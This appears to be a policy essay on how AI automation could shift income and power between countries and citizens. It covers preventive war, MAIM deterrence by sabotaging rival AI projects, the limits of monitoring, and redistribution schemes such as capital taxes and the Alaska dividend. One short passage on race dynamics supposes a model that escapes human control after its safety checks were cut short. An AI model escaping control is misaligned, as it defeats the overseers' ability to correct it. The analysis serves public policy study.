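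In the very long run, energy and land might become much more valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if capital could replace labour completely, the lasting gains from higher productivity would go to the owners of natural resources, because resources would be the only input nobody could produce more of. Trammell and Patel accept that this could happen eventually but think it may take a long time. Natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

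Even part of that 5 per cent could make the Gulf states very rich, since they have less than 1 per cent of the world's people, but it could not do the same for India, which has over a sixth. Trammell and Patel note that Gulf rulers are also among the large investors who can buy stakes in private AI companies. Owning part of a leading developer may be a better investment than housing its computers, but it gives the Gulf's citizens no more leverage over governments that already rely on oil revenue.

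### Cheap expertise and expensive robots

AI could also supply expertise that poor countries lack. A rural district might have one doctor, who sees 40 patients a day, and 20 nurses who can treat common illnesses but often can't diagnose them. If an AI system made the diagnoses and each nurse treated 15 patients a day, the district could treat 300 more patients a day. AI would make the nurses' work more valuable, because they would still examine patients, give injections and explain the treatment. Korinek and Stiglitz call such technology "intelligence assistance" and make a similar point about doctors, who have to explain a diagnosis as well as reach it. A village teacher could use AI to prepare lessons in subjects that nobody nearby knows well, and a small town could use it to check a bridge design before paying an engineer to inspect the site.

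Some evidence suggests that AI helps less skilled people most. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers 15 per cent more productive, with larger gains for beginners. But Raymond and Dillon found that employers can respond to such gains by hiring fewer beginners. The hope that AI will benefit less skilled workers is more realistic in clinics and schools, where far more people need help than staff can serve, than in call centres, where the number of calls is limited.

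Poor countries would keep many manual jobs after rich countries had automated them, because their workers earn less than a robot would cost. If a robot costs $20,000 a year to own and run, it saves money by replacing a builder who earns $50,000 but not one who earns $3,000. As in Restrepo's model, though, the cost of a robot would limit how far wages in those jobs could rise.

Official estimates of the gains are modest. World Bank economists think that South Asia has limited exposure to AI because so many people there do farm or other manual work. About 15 per cent of workers could become more productive with AI, according to the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), and listings that ask for AI skills offer about 30 per cent more pay. The International Monetary Fund's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa adds about 4 per cent to GDP over ten years, which is far too little to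 close the gap with rich countries. These estimates also assume that AI remains a tool that people use, so they don't cover full automation.

### Losing a voice abroad

A country that sells useful work has allies among its customers. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $45,000 a year in Ohio and $15,000 in Manila. A law against offshoring would cost American employers $30,000 a year for each job, so they would lobby against it. If AI could do the job for $15,000, the law would cost them nothing, so they would have no reason to object, and the Philippines would lose its allies in Washington even before it lost any contracts.

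International institutions could reinforce this loss. Votes at the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial crises, depend largely on the size of each country's economy, so countries that fell far behind would have a weaker claim to votes when they might need loans most. Korinek and Stiglitz add that rich countries' policies mostly determine which technologies people develop, and call for international rules on data, competition and tax that would give poorer countries more say.

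Workers in these countries could be in a weak position at home as well. Workers in Europe and North America won labour laws and welfare states while industry needed them. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could weaken workers in developing countries before they gain similar rights.

But exports are only one source of international influence. India has nuclear weapons, a large army and more potential customers than any other country, and the Philippines matters to American military planners because it is close to Taiwan. The countries with most to fear are poor ones that have neither military importance nor anything else that richer countries want. India and the Philippines can still bargain because American companies rely on their engineers and call centres. Both governments could ask for guaranteed access to AI models in return for keeping their markets open, and they would probably get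 better terms now than after those companies had automated the work.

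## Preventive attack: how an expected shift in power could start a war

India and the Philippines can ask for better terms now because their bargaining power may soon fade. A country with strong armed forces has the more dangerous option of attacking a rival while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call an attack preventive if it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike. If AI is about to make one country much stronger than another, a preventive attack by the country falling behind is the most direct way the fifth step of the argument could lead to war.

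### Why a promise to be generous may not be enough

War destroys lives and property, so two countries in a dispute could nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why sensible governments sometimes fight anyway. One answer is that each side hides its strength and bluffs about its willingness to fight. Another, the commitment problem, is that no court can make a country keep its promises, so a country that is growing stronger can't bind itself to be generous once it is strong.

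Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the rich rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model had the same problem when they promised money to the poor. Those rulers could solve it by giving the poor the vote, but a rising country can't give its rival a vote in its decisions.

Suppose a declining country and a rising one both want a canal that will earn 1 unit of income a year for eleven years, including this one. A war would cost each side a one-time 0.5 units, and the winner would keep all the income. The declining country has a 50% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance from next year on.

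Each side can expect 5.0 from a war now (half of 11, minus 0.5). Both would do better by sharing the income equally, for 5.5 each. But next year the rising country could expect 8.5 from a war (nine-tenths of the remaining 10, minus 0.5), so it would not settle for less. It can therefore credibly promise its rival at most 1.5 from those ten years. Even if the rising country also gives up all of this year's income, the declining country gets only 2.5 from peace, half of what it can expect from attacking now.

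As Fearon points out, the declining country in this example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not expect its rival to attack, and neither country misjudges the other or enjoys fighting.

The result changes if we alter the numbers:

| Version of the example | War now | Best peaceful deal | Better for the declining country |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.0 | 2.5 | War |
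| Only one later year instead of ten | 0.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| Chance of winning falls by 4 percentage points a year | 5.0 | 6.1 | Peace |
| Chance of winning falls only to four in ten | 5.0 | 5.5 | Peace |
| War costs each side 5 instead of 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Peace |

Speed matters because a rising country can compensate its rival for a small loss of power but not for a large one. Powell shows that war follows when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides save by not fighting. In the original example, the value of war to the rising country jumps from 5.0 to 8.5 within a year, while peace saves the two sides only 1.0. If the declining country's chance of winning instead falls by 4 percentage points a year, that chance still ends up at one in ten. But the country never loses more than 0.9 by waiting a year, and the rising country can cover that loss out of the year's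 income.

The shift also has to last at least four later years for war to be better than peace for the declining country. A shorter lead can still be dangerous. If the rising country knew that the odds would return to even after one year, it would have a reason to attack during that year, because war would be worth 8.5 to it and peace at most 6.0.

Fearon suggests that a rising country could sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers once had a custom called compensation, under which a country that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A country that led in AI could share its models or chips. But giving away a source of power can create another commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A concession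 over Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced chips, could raise the same fear on a far larger scale.

### Rivals that fought and rivals that did not

The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In the best-known case, in 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them, and that Russia would then push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise ten years later.

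Even here, fear of decline was only part of the cause. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria-Hungary impose its will on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the fear made them much more willing to risk a war, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that such motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

Other shifts in power happened peacefully. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy without a war between them. The Soviet Union fell behind the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and then collapsed, but never attacked it to prevent this. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

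This record is not enough to estimate the probability of war reliably. Taylor's claim is about wars that happened, so it can't show how often a shift in power leads to one. There have been few great powers, and the cases differ in other ways that could explain the outcomes equally well. For example, Britain had a more threatening rival in Germany, and Soviet leaders knew that a war with the United States could destroy both countries. These shifts were also slow. The American rise took decades, so it resembles the version of the example in which the odds change by a few percentage points a year. If AI changed the balance of power within a year or two, neither the wars nor the peaceful cases would be a close precedent.

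### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that national power will come to depend on chips, and they expect a sudden shift of this kind. Their greatest concern is superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. If only one country had it, that country could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, perhaps including a defence that made their nuclear missiles useless. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far.

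It proposes that governments turn this prospect into a system of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that tried to dominate the world through AI would know that others would disable its project. They might start by secretly sabotaging the training of its models, then use open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. To make mistakes less likely, governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack and agree to inspections. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

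The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped keep the peace in the Cold War. But under MAIM, states threaten to attack in response to a rival's research, rather than in response to an attack.

#### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is a detailed criticism by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. Deterrence requires a threshold that both sides understand and can monitor. Hendrycks has proposed setting it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that waiting until then would be very late to intervene, and that a country could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack.

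Recent progress supports the second objection. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish unaided roughly doubled between March and October 2026, but no week was an obvious moment for another government to object. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, so even an accurate report on a new model may soon be out of date.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

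The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because a government knows when it is attacking a grid, while an AI company may cross a vague threshold through ordinary work. A vague threshold is therefore riskier for AI than for power grids, unless governments talk often enough to warn each other.

#### Seeing what a rival is doing

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could track each other's AI progress well enough. Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing power than they expected. The work is also spread across many companies, some with several sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it. Spying creates another danger, because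 an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also steal its methods.

Mistaking a harmless AI project for a dangerous one, or the reverse, could be disastrous. Suppose a spy agency examines 100 foreign AI projects, one of which is dangerous. If it recognises a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly raises the alarm over 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it can expect about five false alarms and 0.9 true ones. About 85 per cent of its alarms would be false, so a government that sabotaged every suspected project would mostly attack harmless ones.

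Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve that information. They are right about the race, but a government that had publicly accepted sabotage as legitimate might act on weaker evidence.

MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. Governments are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

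In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Miles Brundage describes a method that might help. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second, so inspectors could check how a country used most of its chips and treat the rest as a possible secret project. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 950,000, a secret project could have at most 50,000. This would work less well if a better algorithm let 50,000 chips do the job of a million.

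#### Whether sabotage would stop anything

A project that uses several data centres would be hard to disable. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. If saboteurs spoil a training run, the developer can resume from an earlier saved copy. In exercises where participants played the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed their AI projects but did not stop them.

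Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate the options for attack. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and depend on fragile supply chains for their chips. A developer that had to protect its data centres and chip supply would have less money for research.

Slowing a project could make war less likely, since a gradual shift in power leaves room for a peaceful deal. But sabotage that delayed a sudden shift by two years, without making it more gradual, would only postpone the risk of war.

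The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise another difficulty. A government loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged. If the project has even a 30 per cent chance of surviving, the government might as well continue. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on its other industries. MIRI considers such threats far more dangerous, because a limited scheme for disabling computers could turn into a much wider conflict.

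Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating step by step would give the other government many chances to back down, and that its refusal to do so would prove its hostile intentions. Escalation might also convince that government that it was under attack and had to finish its project quickly.

Permanent sabotage could be worse than war for both sides. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which holding off a threat year after year costs more than trying to eliminate it. In the canal example, fighting costs the two countries 1.0 in total. If the declining country could keep the odds even by spending 0.1 a year on sabotage, it would spend 1.1 over eleven years, and no division of the remaining income would leave both sides better off than war.

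### Reassurance and resilience

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could never trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They accept that a public promise would be weak by itself, because the gains from dominating the world could outweigh any damage to a country's reputation, and because a later president might have different aims. They therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult for the United States to threaten another country's survival, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that its AI models follow.

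Patell and Guest point out that a promise does not have to be perfect if rivals are unsure of the danger. A rival may doubt that AI could give one country such dominance, that the United States would achieve it first, or that the United States would then use its power to destroy others. If the declining country in the example gave each of these a one-in-two chance, it would put the chance of the disastrous shift at one in eight. The best peaceful deal would then be worth 6.0 to it, more than the 5.0 it could expect from war.

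The declining country could also limit how much it would lose if its rival won the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying entirely on winning. In the example, peace would become the better choice if the declining country protected its computers and weapons well enough that its chance of winning a war fell only to four in ten. One advantage of resilience over MAIM is that a government can start on it alone, without knowing exactly what its rival is doing.

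### Nuclear weapons and countries that fall behind

Fearon returned to preventive war in the 2025 collection and argued that nuclear weapons would still protect countries without advanced AI. They already protect North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, a country that small would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

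A country with superior AI could remove this protection only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stopping every one it launched. If the rival had 100 launchers, and an attack on each had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). AI might improve these odds by finding submarines or mobile missiles, but nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and move its launchers at random. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities.

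This is the best reason to doubt that an economic lead in AI would become military domination, at least between countries with nuclear weapons. It also weakens the case for preventive war. The last row of the table, where war costs each side 5, shows roughly why. War now is worth only 0.5 to the declining country. Waiting is worth at least 1, because the country would keep this year's income even if its rival later found a perfect defence and took the canal for the remaining ten years. Nuclear war would look better than waiting only to a government that feared for its survival, not just its income or influence.

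Some governments might come to fear such a shift in power. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about what a technology can do, which may be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's superintelligence. Patell and Guest report that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

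Nuclear protection also has limits. Only a few countries have nuclear weapons, so India could rely on them and the Philippines could not. They deter invasion much better than they deter seizures of less important territory, because a nuclear threat is less believable there. They also protect the government rather than its people. For example, North Korea's weapons deter other countries from invading to remove its rulers, but its citizens have hardly any say in what those rulers do.

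### How a conflict could become an existential catastrophe

A deliberate nuclear attack to stop an AI project seems unlikely, for the reasons Fearon gives. A smaller attack that escalated is easier to imagine. If each strike on a data centre had a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, ten strikes would have about an 18 per cent chance of doing so (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). Such a war would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never rebuild, or if one country emerged with permanent control over everyone else.

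Leaders might also have much less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, later wrote that the administration would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. AI advisers could help leaders understand a crisis faster, but they could also make each side expect a faster attack.

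A race can end in catastrophe even if nobody attacks. Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival and needs six months to check whether a new model will obey its operators. If it does all the checks, it loses the lead, so it has a strong reason to stop after three months. A government that feared domination by a foreign country might encourage it to stop early. If the model then escaped human control, it would threaten the country that won the race as well as the one that lost.

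Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Openness would help by reducing the false alarms that worry Arnold. But a fast race without openness would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe, and a government that believes it is about to win has little reason to be open.

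## Four proposals for keeping income and influence with people

Economists, unions and AI researchers have proposed ways to give people an income and a say in government once machines do their work. Most would tax capital, tax automation, spread the ownership of AI, or keep people able to halt production. An ideal measure would move income to people who have lost their work, leave them with some leverage, and remain effective when companies can move abroad, but none of the four does all of this well.

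### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital, so they want governments everywhere to tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. For example, if the first $1 million were exempt and wealth above that were taxed at 5 per cent a year, someone with $2 million would pay $50,000 and someone with $1 billion would pay nearly $50 million.

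They prefer a tax on capital to one on the income from it because they want to spread ownership as well as money. Property is probably harder for a government to take away quietly than a monthly payment, so spreading ownership could preserve a little leverage for people. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

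Capital flight is the most obvious difficulty. Investors can shift capital abroad by building their next machines there, without moving the ones they already have. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If the investor's total capital grows by 5 per cent a year, that country has twice as much as the other after about eight years. At 100 per cent a year, this takes seven months. A fully automated factory also needs no skilled workers nearby, so its owner could put it almost anywhere.

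Governments could prevent this by all charging the same tax, but full automation would make such an agreement harder to enforce. Today's tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so other countries can punish them with little economic loss to themselves. A fully automated haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. The nearest thing to a global capital tax now in force is a 15 per cent minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021 and many have since put into law. It does not cover personal wealth.

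Even a perfect agreement would not answer Albrecht's objection that people can escape a capital tax by saving less. In the earlier worked example with an elasticity of 2, investors who require a return of 20 per cent stop adding capital when it reaches 36 times its original level, and total wages are then 1.8. If every government takes a fifth of the return, investors need 25 per cent before tax to be left with 20. They then stop adding capital at about 7 times its original level, and total wages are only 1.0. The tax raises 0.36, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

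This objection is strong as long as people work alongside machines, but much weaker under full automation. In the table's row for perfect substitutes, total wages are 0.6 however much capital there is, so the tax can't lower them. It would still slow growth. If owners reinvest everything and earn 20 per cent a year, their capital grows 38-fold in 20 years. If a tax takes a quarter of that return and the recipients spend it, capital grows only 16-fold. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth, but a government in a close race with a rival might not.

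### A tax on automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) proposes taxing companies for each task they automate. In the paper's model, workers spend part of their wages on what their own industry sells, so replacing workers reduces the industry's sales. Each company keeps the full saving from replacing its own workers, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven companies each employ 100 people at $100 a day. AI can do each job for $30, which saves $70. A worker who loses a job replaces 30 per cent of the lost pay and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The company that cut the job bears only a seventh of this, or $5. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so fitting AI to the first job costs $1 a day, to the second $2, and so on. Each company therefore keeps going until the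 next job would cost $65. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop much sooner:

| Each company, per day | Companies decide alone | Companies decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated, out of 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Extra profit compared with no automation | $130 | $595 |
| Income of the original 100 workers | $5,450 | $7,550 |

Owners and workers both do worse when each company decides alone how much to automate, but a company that held back would still lose most of the sales and also give up the savings from automation. A tax of $30 a day on each automated job would make every company stop at 35 jobs.

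Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that several popular remedies would not change the companies' decisions. A basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a company automates. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a company earns, so the most profitable number of jobs to automate stays the same. An agreement between the companies would fail because each would gain by breaking it. Retraining does help, to the extent that it leads to new jobs.

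The baseline model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spend some of their profits on these products, the trap weakens but usually doesn't disappear. A greater limitation is that the tax corrects only for lost sales, not for lost leverage. Suppose the cost of fitting AI to a job rose by 35 cents with each further job automated, instead of by $1. Companies would then do best by automating all 100 jobs, even if they decided together. The correct tax would still be $30, but it would save no jobs.

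The tax would also be difficult to collect. Much of AI's apparent effect on American employment so far has come from reduced hiring, and a new company that starts with AI has no workers to replace. Officials would have to guess how many people it would otherwise have employed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that one country's tax could drive automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those some governments use in carbon policy. Such charges would be hard to set for an imported AI service, because it can replace office workers without any goods passing through a port.

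While AI still needs people to build it, a government could also tax those people. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), the pay of engineers and researchers who build AI rises faster than GDP, while the pay of workers it replaces falls. Keeping the replaced workers as well off as before requires a tax on AI builders that rises initially but later falls because the economy keeps growing. Keeping the replaced workers' share of GDP constant requires a tax that never stops rising. If one company controls AI, its early profits are too small for a tax on them to cover these workers' losses.

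Some of those who would pay higher taxes say they are willing to. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich. These statements do not commit either company to support any particular bill.

### Public ownership and the Alaska dividend

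The best-known public fund that pays dividends is in Alaska. In 1976 Alaskans voted by 75,588 to 38,518 to put at least a quarter of the state's income from mineral royalties and leases into a permanent fund. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations* explains that they chose a constitutional amendment partly so that the legislature could not spend the fund without another popular vote.

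Each year Alaska withdraws 5 per cent of its Permanent Fund's average value over five years. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, this comes to $4.0 billion for the 2027 financial year. Part of the money goes to residents in equal dividends and the rest pays for public services.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. For decades a formula in ordinary state law set the payment. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, so Alaskans received $1,022 instead of about $2,000 (The Nome Nugget's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds reduction of PFD*). Three current and former legislators sued and lost. The court's decision treats the dividend like any other budget item (quoted in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*). The legislature has since set the amount in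 budget negotiations (Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024)).

| Year | Payment per person | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After the governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Election year |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Election year; includes an energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Smallest ever after inflation |
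| 2026 | $1,200 | Election year; includes $200 for energy costs |

Alaska's lawmakers have approved larger Permanent Fund dividends in election years since 2020, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). This suggests that voters have some power over the dividend, although there are other explanations. For example, Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, attributes the $200 increase in 2026 to higher oil prices caused by the Iran war.

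In 2025 Alaska's governor proposed a dividend of about $3,900 and the legislature approved $1,000 (KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). The larger payment would have used about 70 per cent of that year's withdrawal from the fund, which also supplies most of the state's unrestricted general budget. The smaller one cost $685 million, or 18 per cent of the withdrawal. Alaskans lost the difference because the dividend competed with schools and health care, not because the government had stopped needing them.

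The payments matter to poorer households, but they are far too small to replace wages. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025, or about $121,000 per recipient. At the same rate of withdrawal, paying everyone $20,000 a year would require a fund of $400,000 per person, even if none of the money withdrawn went to public services. Only an economy that AI had made much richer could easily afford this for a whole country.

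*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes two plans for sharing AI wealth. Garman's 2025 plan would require large companies to transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. A company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so it could not avoid contributing by moving its data centres abroad. Under a 2026 plan by Larsen and colleagues, governments would limit the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

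Both plans would redistribute income, and Garman's is better protected against capital flight. Neither would do much for people in a poor country where AI companies sell little, unless rich countries agreed to include them. If the government controlled the fund, it could end up relying on taxpayers as little as an oil state does. Giving each person a share they can't sell reduces this danger, provided the government can't cancel the shares. Both plans are still proposals, and no country has a permanent basic income.

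### What still works when machines do everything

Growiec and colleagues compare these measures at two stages, one in which people still do some essential tasks and one after full automation. In their model, production requires both physical capital, such as robots and chips, and instructions from people or AI. Developers can copy AI software cheaply, but each robot has to be built, so after full automation physical capital becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all income.

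| Measure | Income before full automation | Income after full automation | Ownership of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving everyone a share of capital | More equal | More equal | More equal |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | More equal | More equal | Unchanged |
| Permits for robots and compute, paid out equally | More equal | More equal | Unchanged |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out equally | Somewhat more equal | Somewhat more equal | Unchanged |
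| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Somewhat more equal | Somewhat more equal | Unchanged |
| Tax on AI software, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row is about the long run. A "token tax", which charges for each small unit of text that an AI model processes, could help for a while. If companies spend 10 per cent of GDP on AI software, a 20 per cent tax on that spending raises 2 per cent of GDP. If software later becomes so cheap that they spend only 0.1 per cent of GDP on it, the same tax raises 0.02 per cent.

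A tax on consumption avoids Albrecht's objection because it doesn't penalise saving, so it may be a good choice while people still work. It would raise much less if most output later went into new data centres or weapons, which nobody consumes. A tax on natural resources has the advantage that landowners can't move their land abroad, but Trammell and Patel note that it can't raise more than the resources earn, which is now about 5 per cent of income.

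How a payment grows matters as much as how a government funds it. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, a fixed basic income would lose about 97 per cent of its value relative to the economy in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. A share of capital rises in value automatically, which is a good reason to prefer it.

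The comparison shows the direction of each effect but not its size, and it assumes that people keep control of AI. It also measures only how equally a country divides income and property, so a dictator who paid everyone the same would score as well as a democracy.

### A payment that someone can withdraw

All these measures share the weakness that a government could stop paying people who no longer had any leverage, much as the rulers promised workers money only while a revolt was possible.

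The best reply is that voters who control the state don't have to rely on the generosity of AI's owners, because the state can force them to pay taxes. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should even become easier if democracy lasts. A government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

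This reply is convincing about the owners, but it depends on voters keeping control of the state. An election can protect a dividend only if officials, courts and armed forces, human or automated, obey the winner. Even then, the dividend's legal form matters. Alaska's governor could halve the dividend because only an ordinary law guaranteed it, while a constitutional amendment protected the fund itself. A country could protect its AI dividend by putting the payment itself in the constitution, but this would leave less money for emergencies.

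Trammell and Patel also suggest that people who are no longer needed for production could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction. They compare this to going to the gym after physical work disappears, since both replace something that work used to provide. This is a dangerous foundation for democracy, because people who wanted to cause harm rather than bargain would have the same ability, and a government with good surveillance would have strong reason to remove it.

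### Keeping the power to stop production

Collective bargaining is the only measure already in wide use that aims directly at giving workers leverage. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reported that unions had won limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI. It recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier for Americans to form unions.

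Such agreements last only while the employer needs workers or a court will enforce them. Unions could use their remaining leverage to win something that outlasts the jobs, such as shares in the company. Employers wouldn't offer these voluntarily, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show. In the example with seven companies, a company that gave its workers $1 of profit would get back only 7 cents in sales. A strike could force the company to share its profit, but a union can't strike against a foreign AI service that takes the employer's customers.

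Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later to give individuals AI systems that serve them directly. They also want stronger protection against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise control in the name of security. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour scarce and essential forever. They are probably right, because companies would have a reason to replace workers fully as soon as that became cheaper. But even a delay of ten years could give a country time to pass laws while its workers still had leverage.

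Governments could also require human approval for some kinds of production, but the legal right to withhold approval is worth only as much as it costs to bypass. Suppose a power company needs its operators' consent to produce electricity worth $10 million a day. If the fine for ignoring them is $100,000 a day, the company will never pay more than that for their consent.

A more radical proposal is to build a right to strike into the machines. Each robot and data centre could contain a chip that let it run only with regular permission, and every citizen could withdraw a share of that permission. If the machines stopped when more than a quarter of citizens refused, people without jobs could still hold a general strike. But a quarter of the population could also shut down hospitals that everyone else relies on, and companies might buy unlocked machines abroad. The system would have to cover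 military robots too, or a government could use them to remove the locks from other machines.

A simpler safeguard is to have several independent bodies pay people's income. Suppose one agency pays everyone $2,000 a month and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping within a decade. If four independent agencies each pay $500 and each has the same chance of stopping, the chance of losing everything falls to 1 in 10,000. The average loss is the same, and there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one payment stops, but people would be much less afraid to criticise any one agency. Some of the agencies could be in other countries, which would help people whose own government was poor or hostile. The agencies would all need separate sources of money, because a government that collected the taxes for all four could stop every payment at once.
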